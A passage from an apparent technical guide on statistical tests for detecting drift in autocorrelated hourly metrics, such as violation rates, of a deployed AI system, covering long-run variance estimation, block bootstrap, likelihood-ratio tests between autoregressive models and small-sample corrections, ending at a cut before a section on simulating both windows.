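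A tolerance can hide the problem. SageMaker's t-test checks whether the means differ by more than a margin that the user sets, and Dolin and colleagues recommend a similar margin. With a margin of 0.5 in the running example, the test signals when the averages differ by more than 0.85. If nothing has changed, it signals less than 2 per cent of the time, even with φ = 0.6. But if the mean has risen by exactly 0.5, which the operator considers acceptable, it signals 16 per cent of the time instead of 2.5 per cent.

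### Why shuffling the values does not work

A permutation test appears to avoid these formulas. The operator pools all 360 values, shuffles them, labels the first 300 as the reference and the rest as the monitoring window, and records the difference between their averages. After repeating this a few thousand times, the operator checks whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) explains that the guarantee for finite samples rests on the randomisation hypothesis, which for this test means that every ordering of the data is equally likely if nothing has changed. The paper is about testing for autocorrelation, but the condition applies generally.

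A permutation test assumes that every ordering of the data is equally likely, but in an autocorrelated series, orderings that keep high values together are more likely than those that scatter them. Shuffling breaks up the long runs above and below the mean that make real window averages vary so much. The differences between window averages have a standard deviation of about 0.18 after shuffling, compared with 0.35 in the real series. The permutation test therefore underestimates this variation, as the t-test does, and has the same false-alarm rate of 33 per cent.

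*A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) applied a permutation test to simulated AR(1) series of 1,000 values, with 200 runs at each level of autocorrelation. The nominal false-positive rate was 5 per cent, but the actual rate became very large as the autocorrelation rose. The wild bootstrap, which leaves the data in order and multiplies the terms of the test statistic by autocorrelated random weights, kept the rate within the 5 per cent limit. That experiment tested for interactions between three series, but *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) uses the same idea to compare the distributions of two time series. It measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy and proves that the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as the series get longer. Its examples include audio signals, and neither paper used metrics from a deployed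 AI system.

### Estimating the long-run variance

The most direct fix is to keep the t-test and replace the sample variance with an estimate of the long-run variance. The estimator must leave out the longer lags or give them less weight, because the sample variance plus twice the sum of all sample autocovariances is zero for every series. That total equals the square of the summed deviations from the sample mean, divided by n, and those deviations always sum to zero.

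Econometricians have worked on this since the 1980s. The best-known solution, by Newey and West, gives less weight to longer lags and none beyond a limit L, the bandwidth. Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024), in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, give the formula with the common Bartlett weights. If c_j is the sample autocovariance at lag j, the estimate is

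c_0 + 2 Σ (1 - j/L) c_j, summed over j = 1 to L - 1

This method does not require an AR model, but it assumes that the series is stationary and that its autocorrelations have nearly vanished by lag L. At φ = 0.6, the estimate should be 4 times the variance of a single value. Ignoring the error from estimating the mean, it averages 2.6 times that variance with L = 5, 3.3 times with L = 10 and 3.6 times with L = 20. These shortfalls alone produce false-alarm rates of about 11, 8 and 6 per cent. A larger L reduces the shortfall but makes the estimate noisier. With 300 values, the estimate's standard deviation is roughly 15 per cent of the true value at L = 5 and 30 per cent at L = 20, and the test signals too easily whenever the estimate is too low. At φ = 0.8 with L = 10, the estimate averages 5.4 times the variance of a single value instead of the required 9, and the false-alarm rate is about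 13 per cent before allowing for noise.

The older theory treats the estimated long-run variance as if it were exact. Fixed-bandwidth (or fixed-b) theory sets L at a fixed fraction of the sample size and adjusts the thresholds for the randomness of the estimate, much as the t-distribution does for small independent samples. *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2013) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Neave. According to *The Fixed-b Limiting Distribution and the ERP of HAR Tests Under Nonstationarity* (2021), simulations have shown that fixed-b thresholds give more accurate false-alarm rates than the older method when a series is strongly autocorrelated but stationary. However, *Controlling the Size of Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2016) notes that these thresholds often reduce excess false alarms without eliminating them, typically with some loss of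 power.

The 2013 paper studies the size of a test, meaning its highest false-alarm rate over all the patterns of autocorrelation that the user considers possible. If the range of patterns is wide enough, common tests in most cases have either a size of 1 or serious power problems. The difficult cases are those in which φ is close to 1. The series then wanders so slowly that the averages of two windows almost always differ, while the values within each window stay close together and suggest a small variance. An operator whose metric has φ = 0.6 will not encounter this worst case, but the operator needs evidence that φ is well below 1, and 60 values provide little.

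Some weights are also worse than others. Rectangular weights, which count every lag fully up to the limit, can produce a negative variance estimate. *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2017) calculated how tests using these weights perform on samples of 150 values in a set of regression problems. No bandwidth avoided strong distortions of the false-alarm rate, and for many bandwidths the power could not exceed 0.6, however large the real change was.

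### Batch means, thinning and the block bootstrap

A simpler method is to use batch means. The operator divides both windows into batches, such as ten consecutive hours, averages each batch, and runs an ordinary t-test on the 30 reference averages and six monitoring averages. This assumes the batches are long enough that their averages are nearly independent. At φ = 0.6, neighbouring batches of ten have a correlation of about 0.11, and a t-test that pools the variance of the two windows has a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent. At φ = 0.8, the rate is about 12 per cent. Longer batches are closer to independent, but batches of 30 would leave only two averages for the monitoring window. An hourly metric is already a batch mean of individual outputs, and an autocorrelation of 0.6 shows that one-hour batches are too short.

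The operator can also thin the series, for example by keeping only every sixth value. The control charts of Nguyen and colleagues similarly assume that enough time passes between samples for the dependence to disappear. At φ = 0.6, values six hours apart have a correlation of 0.05, so the false-alarm rate drops to about 6 per cent. But thinning wastes more of the data than batch means do, because it leaves ten values in the monitoring window, worth about nine independent ones, while the full window was worth 15.

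The block bootstrap is a permutation test's closest valid relative, because it rearranges stretches of the series and leaves the order within each stretch alone. For a test of the mean it works as follows:

1. Subtract from each window its own average, so that no difference remains.
2. Build an artificial reference window from 30 randomly drawn blocks of ten consecutive values, and an artificial monitoring window from six such blocks. The same block may appear more than once.
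3. Record the difference between the averages of the two artificial windows, and repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Signal drift if the real difference is larger, ignoring its sign, than 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

The block bootstrap also works with statistics that have no simple correction factor, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap. For these, it makes sense to draw both artificial windows from the reference, so that they share one distribution. Because neighboring values are unrelated where two blocks join, averages built from blocks of ten vary slightly too little. At φ = 0.6 their variance factor is about 3.3 instead of 4, the same shortfall as in a Bartlett variance estimate with a bandwidth of 10.

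All three methods become unreliable when persistence is strong relative to the length of the windows. At φ = 0.95, a disturbance takes 13.5 hours to lose half its size, and the variance factor is 39. Even 50-hour blocks would capture only about 25 of that 39, and the reference window contains only six such blocks. The 60 deployment values carry about as much information as two independent ones, so the operator needs a longer monitoring window before any of these repairs is worth trying.

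### A moving-sum test with and without the correction

Yang and colleagues measured how much a long-run variance correction helps, using simulated sensor readings rather than an AI system. Their method estimates each sensor's mean and variance from 200 historical values. At every step, it adds up each sensor's latest 100 deviations from that mean, and it raises an alarm when the combined sums from 100 sensors become too large. Each step compares a recent window with a reference, as a two-window test does, but the monitoring is continuous. The noise followed an AR(1) process with innovations of standard deviation 1, and the change came at step 5,000 of 10,000. They compared the uncorrected test with one that used the long-run variance and one that only raised the thresholds. The delays below are for a shift of 1 in all 100 sensors, with 1,000 runs per setting.

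| φ | False positives, uncorrected | False positives, long-run variance | Delay, uncorrected | Delay, higher thresholds | Delay, long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 46 | 46 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 63.49 | 0.30 | 40 | 49 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 499.42 | 0.43 | 33 | 61 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 4,219.42 | 0.64 | 4 | 499 | 4,980 |

The paper does not define the unit of its false-positive figures. They cannot be percentages, and they exceed the number of runs, so they are useful only for comparing methods. Even a modest autocorrelation of 0.25 gives the uncorrected test far too many false positives, and the correction removes nearly all of the excess. The uncorrected test's short delays are not an advantage, because it was raising alarms almost constantly.

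At φ = 0.75, however, the corrected test almost never detected the change. Its average delay was 4,980 steps, and monitoring ended 5,000 steps after the change. A shift half as large already went almost undetected at φ = 0.5. The correction is only partly responsible. At φ = 0.75, the average of 100 values has a standard error of about 0.4, so a shift of 1 amounts to 2.5 standard errors. To save communication, each sensor reports to the centre only when its statistic exceeds 3.44, so most sensors would not have reported even with the exact long-run variance.

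Yang and colleagues conclude that neither correction works for highly autocorrelated data, and suggest applying the test to the residuals of an AR model instead. If the model fits, the residuals are close to independent and the ordinary thresholds are roughly right. But this doesn't recover the lost precision. When the mean of the running example rises from 5 to 6, the residuals rise by 1 in the first hour but by only 0.4 in each later hour, because the model predicts the rest from the previous value. Over 60 hours, a rise of 0.4 in independent residuals with a standard deviation of 1 is about 3.1 standard errors, the same as a rise of 1 in the original scores when the operator uses the correct long-run variance.

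## The likelihood-ratio test between two autoregressive models

Batch means and long-run variances correct a comparison of averages for autocorrelation, but drift can also change the persistence or the innovation variance. The likelihood-ratio test compares all the parameters at once by measuring how much better the data are fit by a separate AR model for each window than by one shared model.

### The likelihood of an AR model

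In an AR(p) model with normal innovations, each value has a normal distribution given the p values before it. Its mean is c + φ_1 x_(t-1) + ... + φ_p x_(t-p) and its variance is σ². The likelihood is the probability density of the observed data, seen as a function of the parameters. Multiplying the densities of n values and taking the logarithm gives

ln L = -(n/2) ln(2πσ²) - (1/(2σ²)) Σ e_t²

where e_t = x_t - c - φ_1 x_(t-1) - ... - φ_p x_(t-p) is the error of the one-step prediction. Statisticians call this the conditional likelihood, because it takes the first p values as given. In the running example, suppose the operator also has the score from the hour before each window. The two windows then yield 300 and 60 residuals.

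The constant and the φs appear only in the sum of squares. Whatever σ² is, their best values are those that minimise this sum, so an ordinary regression of each value on a constant and its p predecessors finds them. Let RSS be the smallest sum. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

-n/(2σ²) + RSS/(2σ⁴) = 0, and so s² = RSS/n

With s² in place of σ², the last term of ln L becomes -n/2, and

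-2 ln L_max = n ln s² + n(1 + ln 2π)

The quality of the fit therefore depends on the data only through the residual variance s².

### From two fits to one statistic

Let the windows have n0 and n1 residuals, and let N be their sum. If each window has its own parameters, the two likelihoods multiply, so their logarithms add up. For the shared model, the operator runs one regression on the rows of both windows. The terms with 1 + ln 2π cancel in the difference, which leaves

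Λ = N ln s²_pooled - n0 ln s²_0 - n1 ln s²_1

Λ is never negative, because two separate models can always fit at least as well as one. *Comparing climate time series* (DelSole and Tippett, 2020) derives a statistic of this form for climate simulations, and *Multiple Change Point Detection and Validation in Autoregressive Time Series Data* (Ma, Grant and Sofronov, 2019) uses one for neighbouring segments of unequal length.

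The separate models together have 2(p+2) parameters and the shared model has p+2, so the hypothesis of no drift imposes p+2 restrictions. In long windows, the estimates are approximately normal and the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic near its maximum. Λ is then close to the squared distance between the two sets of estimates, measured in standard errors and adjusted for correlations among the estimates. Without drift, this squared distance is approximately a sum of p+2 squared independent standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with p+2 degrees of freedom.

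This argument depends on several conditions. The series must be stationary within each window, with persistence well short of a random walk. The model must have enough lags, and the innovations must be independent and close to normal. Both windows must be long, since in short ones Λ tends to exceed the chi-squared critical value too often. The operator must also choose the boundary between the windows without looking at the data. The release date meets this condition, but an engineer who tests a week because it looked bad on a dashboard violates it.

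In simulations, Ma and colleagues scanned each series for likely boundaries and then applied the likelihood-ratio test at those boundaries, using the same data. In AR(1) series of 1,024 values without any change, the procedure reported changes in 21 to 34 per cent of runs, even though it corrected for the number of tests. Using the same data for both steps is a likely cause.

### The running example

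Suppose the operator obtains these estimates:

| Fit | c | φ | Mean, c/(1-φ) | Innovation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference window alone | 2.00 | 0.600 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Monitoring window alone | 2.48 | 0.600 | 6.2 | 1.10 |
| Shared model | 1.85 | 0.645 | 5.2 | 1.045 |

Then

Λ = 360 ln 1.045 - 300 ln 1.00 - 60 ln 1.10 = 15.85 - 0 - 5.72 = 10.13

An AR(1) model has three parameters, so the test uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose 5 per cent limit is 7.81. The p-value is about 0.0175, so the test signals drift. The shared model has a higher φ than either separate model because it allows only one level, and so it treats the 60 hours spent mostly above the old average as persistence.

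DelSole and Tippett show how to split such a statistic into two parts. The separate fits have sums of squares of 300 and 66, so with separate coefficients but a common variance, that variance would be s²_w = 366/360, or 1.017. Then

Λ = (N ln s²_w - n0 ln s²_0 - n1 ln s²_1) + N ln(s²_pooled / s²_w)

The first part depends only on the difference between the innovation variances, and the second measures the difference between the coefficients. Without drift, the two parts are approximately independent. Here the first is 0.23, below its limit of 3.84 (one degree of freedom), and the second is 9.90, above its limit of 5.99 (two degrees of freedom), so almost all the evidence of drift comes from the coefficients.

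Operators who borrow existing code should check whether it tests for a change in the mean. DelSole and Tippett let each series keep its own constant, because climate scientists usually remove the mean before analysis. Ma and colleagues subtract each segment's average, though they say that including the mean would be straightforward. Both versions impose p+1 restrictions instead of p+2. In the example, they would give a statistic of about 0.23, below the limit of 5.99, and so miss a rise of almost one standard deviation in the violation score.

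DelSole and Tippett tried their version of the test on ten climate models, each with 500 simulated years of an index of Atlantic Ocean circulation. They compared the first 250 years of each model with the last 250 years of every model, including its own. The test found no significant difference between the two halves of any one model, but found differences between most pairs of different models, except for some from the same institution. Ten comparisons are too few to verify a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the result is consistent with it. Their simulated 5 per cent limit for six restrictions was 12.7, close to the chi-squared value of 12.6.

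### Earlier versions of the test

The part of Λ that concerns the coefficients is closely related to a test that the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. Chow compared one regression over two periods with two separate regressions. With k coefficients in each regression, the statistic is

F = [(RSS_pooled - RSS_0 - RSS_1) / k] / [(RSS_0 + RSS_1) / (N - 2k)]

In the example, k is 2 and the pooled sum of squares is 376.2, so F is (10.2/2) / (366/356), or 4.96. The 5 per cent limit is about 3.0 and the p-value is 0.0075, almost the same as the 0.0071 from the second part of Λ. Chow's test assumes that the innovation variance is the same in both periods. Its F-distribution is exact for normal noise and fixed explanatory variables, but in an AR model the explanatory variables are earlier values of the series, so the distribution is only approximate. Dufour and Kiviet (1996) derived exact tests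 for regressions that include one lagged value and have normal disturbances.

Other statisticians arrived at the likelihood-ratio test by comparing spectra, which describe how much of a series' variance comes from slow and from fast fluctuations. Coates and Diggle (1986), in *Tests For Comparing Two Estimated Spectral Densities*, found that a likelihood-ratio test that assumed a simple shape for the ratio of the two spectra was generally more powerful than non-parametric tests when the series came from different low-order AR processes. Grant and Quinn (2017), in *Parametric Spectral Discrimination*, fitted AR models to the two series instead, and Grant (2022), in a thesis, also found more power in simulations than with non-parametric methods. The advantage is plausible because an AR(1) model summarises a window in three numbers, while the raw spectrum of a 60-value window contains 30 amplitudes.

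Chow's test and the spectral tests compare two given stretches of data. *Testing for a Change in the Parameter Values and Order* (Davis, Huang and Yao, 1995) covers the case where the time of the change is unknown, so the analyst takes the largest statistic over all possible times. After suitable scaling, that maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes extreme values, and the chi-squared limit no longer applies. According to a later paper by Davis, Yao and Hancock, research has since moved from testing towards model selection, which adds a break whenever the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. Testing is more convenient for an operator who must defend a stated false-alarm rate.

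None of these works applies the test to a metric of a deployed AI system. The evidence that it works comes from simulations and from fields such as climate science, so an operator should first try it on stretches of the reference known to be free of drift.

### Testing the mean, the persistence or the variance alone

A restricted test requires only some of the parameters to be equal and leaves the others free, and its degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions. A test of φ checks for a change in persistence, but a test of c alone does not check for a change in level, because the mean μ = c/(1-φ) depends on both parameters. The mean changes with φ at the rate c/(1-φ)², which is 12.5 when c = 2 and φ = 0.6, so a rise in φ of only 0.01 raises the mean by about 0.125.

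If the operator in the example assumes that c has stayed the same and lets only φ differ between the windows, the best fit raises φ from 0.59 to 0.66. Its sum of squares is 366.5, compared with 366 when all parameters can differ. The test of φ then gives a statistic of 9.4 against a critical value of 3.84, which looks like strong evidence of greater persistence, even though the separate estimates of φ are identical. Sixty hours of data can hardly distinguish a higher constant from a slightly higher φ with the old constant, because both raise the mean to about 6.2.

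It is better to write the model in terms of the mean:

x_t - μ = φ(x_(t-1) - μ) + e_t

The operator can then impose one restriction at a time, starting from two separate models:

| Restriction added | Increase in -2 ln L_max | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Same innovation variance | 0.23 | 3.84 |
| Same φ, each window with its own mean | 0.00 | 3.84 |
| Same mean | 9.90 | 3.84 |

The increases add up to Λ = 10.13. The order of the constraints matters because, if the operator forced the means to be equal first, the shift in level would distort the estimates of φ, as it does in the shared model.

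The test of the mean alone has a p-value of 0.0017, a tenth of the full test's, because it uses no degrees of freedom on parameters that have not changed. For a true rise of 1 in the mean, large-sample theory gives it a power of just under 80 per cent, compared with just over 60 per cent for the full test. However, it assumes that φ and σ² are unchanged, and its stated false-alarm rate does not hold if an operator decides to use it only after seeing the data.

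*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) also tests only the mean, but it assumes that the level jumps at once. A jump of 1.2 in the score would make the first residual 1.2 too high and later ones 0.48 too high. If instead the constant rises from 2 to 2.48, all residuals are 0.48 too high from the start, and the score climbs gradually, by 0.48 after one hour, 0.77 after two and 0.94 after three. Over a 60-hour window, the two assumptions give similar results. The jump model makes better use of the first hour after a sudden change, which matters more to an operator who wants an alarm within hours.

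If an operator wants to know whether bad spells last longer, but not whether the hourly surprises have grown, the test should compare φ and let the variances differ between windows. DelSole and Tippett (2026) derive this version for several series at once in *Comparing climate time series*. It has no closed formula, because the estimates of the shared coefficients must give more weight to the window with less noise, and the noise estimates depend on the coefficients. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the coefficients and the noise, and usually settles within four rounds. To test a single parameter for a change, whether the mean, the variance or any one φ, an operator can use the R function *GombayCPA_test*, with limits from large-sample theory or a bootstrap.

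Three separate tests at 5 per cent have a combined false-alarm rate of about 14 per cent. The operator can run the full test first and use the restricted ones only to describe a significant result, or test each parameter at 1.7 per cent. Either way, the report should contain estimates with their uncertainty:

| Parameter | Reference | Monitoring | Change, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
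| Mean μ | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) |
| Persistence φ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 (-0.22 to 0.22) |
| Innovation variance | 1.00 | 1.10 | ratio 1.10 (0.74 to 1.63) |

The mean has clearly risen. Persistence may also have changed, since the data are compatible with a φ of 0.8 in the monitoring window.

### A known or an estimated reference

Some operators store only the fitted reference model and treat its parameters as exact. The test then compares the monitoring data with fixed values c_0, φ_0 and σ_0². If R is the mean squared error of the frozen model's one-step predictions in the monitoring window, the statistic is

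Λ_known = n1 [ln(σ_0² / s²_1) + R/σ_0² - 1]

In the example, the frozen model's predictions are 0.48 too low on average, so R = 1.10 + 0.48² = 1.33. Λ_known is then 14.1, with a p-value of 0.003 instead of 0.0175.

Most of this extra significance is spurious, because the reference estimates come from 300 correlated values and have sampling error too. For each parameter, the variance of the difference between the two windows' estimates is 1 + n1/n0 times the variance of the monitoring estimate alone, a factor of 1.2 here. Without drift, Λ_known therefore behaves like 1.2 times a chi-squared variable, and its false-alarm rate is 9 per cent instead of 5. The rate would be 27 per cent with a reference of 60 values and 5.4 per cent with 3,000. Fixed values are appropriate when they are a standard the system must meet, such as a contractual error rate, because a standard has no sampling error.

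An operator who wants to keep a frozen model can adjust the limit by simulation. Fan and colleagues do this for continuous monitoring, but the recipe also works for two fixed windows:

1. Fit the AR model to the real reference.
2. Simulate a few thousand series without drift from this model, each as long as both windows together.
3. In each simulated series, estimate the parameters again from the reference part and compute the test statistic for the rest.
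4. Use the value that 5 per cent of the simulated statistics exceed as the limit.

This accounts for the random error in the parameters but does not make them more accurate. When Fan and colleagues combined strong autocorrelation with a short reference, their detector was slower than one that ignored the autocorrelation and used a simulated limit. Their detector became faster as the reference grew.

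### Choosing the number of lags

A common way to choose p is Akaike's information criterion (AIC). For each candidate order, the operator fits the model to the same n reference values and computes

AIC(p) = n ln s²_p + 2(p + 2)

The operator selects the order with the lowest AIC. An unnecessary lag reduces n ln s² by a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which exceeds the AIC penalty of 2 in 16 per cent of cases, so the selected model is often slightly too large. The Bayesian criterion, BIC, has a penalty of ln n per parameter, which is 5.7 for 300 values, and the reduction from an unnecessary lag exceeds this in only 1.7 per cent of cases. The operator can also test the last lag directly, since its likelihood-ratio statistic has a chi-squared limit. *Order determination in general vector autoregressions* extends this result to non-stationary series.

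The data often don't point clearly to one order. In the ocean series of DelSole and Tippett, AIC varied little with the order, and the order that minimized it depended on which half of a simulation they used. They considered almost any order above 2 defensible and chose 5. The pattern of significant differences was nearly the same with orders 2 and 10, although higher orders gave fewer significant differences.

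Choosing too few lags is usually a more serious mistake than choosing too many. Fan and colleagues ran their detector with assumed orders of 1, 2, 3 and 5 on series from AR(1), AR(2) and AR(3) processes, after a reference period of 4,000 values. Too many lags slowed detection only slightly, but too few slowed it considerably. Selecting the order by AIC worked almost as well as knowing the true order.

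Using too few lags can also raise the false-alarm rate of a two-window test. For example, the noisily measured violation score from earlier has autocorrelations of 0.3 and 0.18 at the first two lags. An AR(1) model fitted to it has a φ of 0.3 and implies that the variance of the average is 1.9 times what it would be if the values were independent, but the real factor is 2.5. A nominal 5 per cent test of the mean then has a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent, which adding a second lag reduces to about 6 per cent.

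For series that do not follow an AR model of known order, Grant and Quinn proposed fixing the order at the whole-number part of (ln n)^v, where n is the length of the shorter window and v is slightly above 1. Ma and colleagues report that the test then works well for such series but loses some power when a smaller AR model would have been enough. DelSole and Tippett used v = 1, which gives p = 4 for 60 values. The test then has six restrictions and a limit of 12.6, and its power against a rise of 1 in the mean is only about half. In the running example, AR(1) or AR(2) would be a better choice if the reference residuals show no autocorrelation.

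The operator should choose the order p from the reference before looking at the monitoring data, and use the same p for both windows. A shift in level inside the reference tends to make the selected order too high, because extra lags partly fit the shift. *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2015) selects the number of level shifts and the order together, with a penalty for each.

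### Outliers and heavy tails

The normal likelihood squares every residual, so one extreme hour, which may deserve attention but is not drift, can dominate the result. Suppose both windows come from the same process, but one of the 60 monitoring innovations is seven standard deviations above zero. That hour nearly doubles the window's innovation variance and adds about 10 to Λ, as much as the lasting change in the worked example.

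The next residual helps to identify the cause. If the system behaved badly, φ carries 60 per cent of the excess into the next hour, as the model predicts, and the next residual is ordinary. If the grader recorded one wrong value, the model predicts a high score that does not occur, and the next residual is -4.2. An operator who discards a wrong value has to remove its residual and the following p residuals, since all of them depend on it. Reporting Λ with and without the suspicious hour is good practice.

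Heavy tails can also raise the false-alarm rate, even when no single observation is responsible. Ma and colleagues write that the chi-squared distribution holds under much weaker conditions than normality. In large samples this is true of the coefficients, but the comparison of variances depends on the fourth moment of the innovations. If their kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the squared variance) is κ, the variance part of Λ is multiplied by (κ-1)/2. This factor is 1 for normal innovations, whose kurtosis is 3, and 2.5 for double-exponential innovations, whose kurtosis is 6. In the double-exponential case, a nominal 5 per cent test has a false-alarm rate of about 22 per cent for the variance alone and about 16 per cent for all three parameters.

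Aue, Dienes and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction times of monitoring schemes for ARMA time series*, avoid the problem by estimating the variability of the squared residuals from the data. For two windows, this leads to

z = (s²_1 - s²_0) / √(η²(1/n0 + 1/n1))

where η² is the average of (e_t² - s²_0)² over the reference window. The operator compares z with ±1.96. This still requires a finite fourth moment, and a few extreme hours can make η² itself unreliable. For the coefficients, *Empirical Likelihood for Change Point Detection in Autoregressive Models* (2017) replaces the normal likelihood with an empirical one, which does not assume a particular distribution. However, its model has a mean of zero, so it would not detect a rise in the average violation rate.

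### Windows with gaps

A reference from a trial run may end weeks before the monitoring window begins. If the operator joins the two files and runs one regression, the software treats the last reference score as if it came one hour before the first deployment score. Building the regression rows separately for each window and then stacking them avoids this false pair. One false pair among 360 rarely changes the result much, but the same mistake at many small gaps does. If an operator deletes all hours with missing scores from one window and joins the remaining scores, persistence appears to fall, as it does with a longer sampling interval.

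The test does not change when the monitoring window immediately follows the reference window. The last reference score can serve as the starting value of the monitoring window, and the likelihoods still multiply because each factor is conditional on the values before it.

### A version for counts and rates

The normal model fits poorly when violations are rare. If the true violation rate is 0.5 per cent and 200 outputs are graded each hour, one violation is expected per hour, so the observed hourly rate is nearly always 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 per cent. The sampling variance of the observed rate also rises with the true rate, so an increase in the level appears as an increase in the innovation variance, and the restricted tests cannot separate the two changes.

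An autoregressive logistic model works with the counts themselves. Let y_t be the number of violations among m_t graded outputs. The model assumes that y_t has a binomial distribution with probability p_t, where

logit(p_t) = a + b z_(t-1)

and z_(t-1) is the smoothed logit of the previous hour's rate. Standard software for logistic regression can fit it, and up to a constant its log-likelihood is

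ln L = Σ [y_t ln p_t + (m_t - y_t) ln(1 - p_t)]

The operator again fits the model to each window and to both together, and computes

Λ = 2(ln L_0 + ln L_1 - ln L_pooled)

The test now has two restrictions, one for a and one for b, so the limit is 5.99. The binomial distribution fixes the noise for any p_t, and hours with few graded outputs count for less.

Suppose the reference contains 300 violations in 60,000 outputs and the monitoring window contains 84 in 12,000, so the rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. If neighbouring hours are unrelated, b is zero and the test reduces to a comparison of two proportions with one degree of freedom. Λ is then 7.0, which exceeds the limit of 3.84, and the p-value is 0.008.

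This result assumes that the binomial variance is correct. Violations often come in clusters, for instance when one user keeps trying to provoke them, and the counts then vary more than the binomial model predicts. The operator can measure the excess by squaring each hour's deviation from its expected count, dividing by the binomial variance m_t p_t(1 - p_t), and averaging over all hours. If the average is about 2 instead of 1, the usual correction is to halve Λ to 3.5, which is no longer significant.

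The model also underestimates persistence when counts are very low. An hour with one expected violation gives little information about the underlying rate, so b will be close to zero even if that rate stays high for days. The average rate over the previous 24 hours is a better predictor than the last hour's rate.

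## What short windows do to the test

The running example has only 60 deployment values, and an operator who wants an answer within a day would have about 20. With windows this short, the limits from large-sample theory are too low, so the test raises more false alarms than its stated rate. Simulation can largely correct the limits, but the test still has little power, because power depends on how much information the windows contain, which computation cannot increase.

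### Why the estimated persistence is too low

The true mean is unknown, so the operator measures deviations from the window's own average. If the score happens to stay high for most of a short window, the average rises with it, and one long high spell looks like a few small movements around a higher level. The estimate of φ is therefore too low on average. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give the usual approximation for a window of n values:

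bias ≈ -(1 + 3φ)/n

Of this, -2φ/n would remain even if the operator knew the mean, and estimating the mean adds -(1+φ)/n. Fitting a linear trend as well doubles the second part, as van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias*, shows. For the running example, where φ is 0.6 and the true variance factor (1+φ)/(1-φ) is 4, the approximation gives:

| Values in the window | Bias | Average estimate of φ | Variance factor it implies |
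|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | -0.009 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| 60 | -0.047 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| 20 | -0.14 | 0.46 | 2.7 |

If the operator compares the two averages and takes each window's variance factor from its own estimate of φ, the bias alone raises the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5 per cent test to about 6.5 per cent with 60 deployment values and about 10 per cent with 20. Random error makes this worse. With 60 values, the estimate of φ has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the implied factor can easily be anywhere from 2.6 to 4.8. An operator willing to assume that persistence has not changed can avoid most of the problem by using the reference estimate for both windows.

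Solving the bias formula for φ gives a simple correction, in which the operator multiplies the estimate by n, adds 1 and divides by n - 3. This turns an estimate of 0.55 from 60 values back into 0.6. The correction is too crude for very short series. Averaged over φ from -0.95 to 0.95, the formula predicts a bias of -0.067 for 15 values, but Sørbye and colleagues found -0.080 in simulations. They replaced the formula with a curve fitted to a very large number of simulated series, which removed nearly all the bias but made the estimate noisier. With 15 values, the typical total error rose from 0.263 to 0.286, and the correction moved any estimate above 0.5 close to 1. With 30 values, the total error hardly changed, from 0.171 to 0.174. Bias correction is therefore worthwhile for setting limits, but it does not make the estimate of φ more accurate overall.

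### Why the chi-squared limit gives too many false alarms

The likelihood-ratio test has a related problem, because the conditions behind its chi-squared limit hold only roughly in a short window. *Bartlett corrections in beta regression models* (2015) gives the approximation error as order 1/n. In practice, a separate model fitted to 20 values will often represent one slow swing as a new level with low persistence. The shared model cannot, so Λ comes out larger than the theory predicts.

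A longer expansion of the likelihood shows the size of the effect. For an AR(1) model with a constant, and without drift, the average of Λ is approximately

3 + [7/3 + 4φ/(1-φ)] × (1/n0 + 1/n1 - 1/N)

where a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would average exactly 3. With φ = 0.6 and 300 reference values, the average is 3.14 for 60 deployment values and 3.42 for 20. The corresponding false-alarm rates are roughly 6 and 8 per cent. With φ = 0.9 and 60 deployment values, the rate is about 9 per cent. Such expansions are themselves unreliable when windows are very short or φ is close to 1, so these figures are only a guide.

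Models with many lags do worse, because they estimate more parameters from the same few values. In *On the Reliability of Chow Type Tests for Parameter Constancy*, Candelon and Lütkepohl (2001) found that Chow-type tests on systems of several series reject far too often unless the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. An AR(4) model with a constant has six parameters, including the error variance, so a window of 20 values has only about three values for each.

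### The Bartlett correction

The oldest remedy, which Bartlett proposed in 1937, rescales the statistic so that its average is right. If q is the number of restrictions, the operator computes

c = E(Λ)/q

without drift, and compares Λ/c with the usual chi-squared limit. In regular problems the remaining error shrinks with 1/n² instead of 1/n. For the running example, c is 3.14/3, or 1.05. The correction reduces Λ from 10.13 to 9.67 and raises the p-value from 0.0175 to about 0.022, so the test still signals drift.

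Formulas for c exist for tests on a single series. Lagos and Morettin (2004), in *Improvement of the Likelihood Ratio Test Statistic in ARMA Models*, give one in matrix form for a family of models that includes AR(p). Van Giersbergen (2009), in *Bartlett Correction in the Stable AR(1) Model with Intercept and Trend*, derived c for tests of φ and found that it increases with φ, tending to infinity as φ approaches 1. He concluded that the corrections help in small samples but are "not the ultimate panacea". Dividing a statistic by a constant changes only the scale of its distribution, and when persistence is strong the shape is wrong too.

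For a model without a convenient formula for c, the operator can estimate c by simulation, as Rocke suggested in 1989. The operator simulates series without drift, averages their statistics and divides the average by q. This takes fewer simulations than estimating the limit directly, because an average settles down faster than the far tail of a distribution. *Bootstrap Bartlett correction in inflated beta regression* (2015) describes the method for a different kind of model.

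### Simulating both windows

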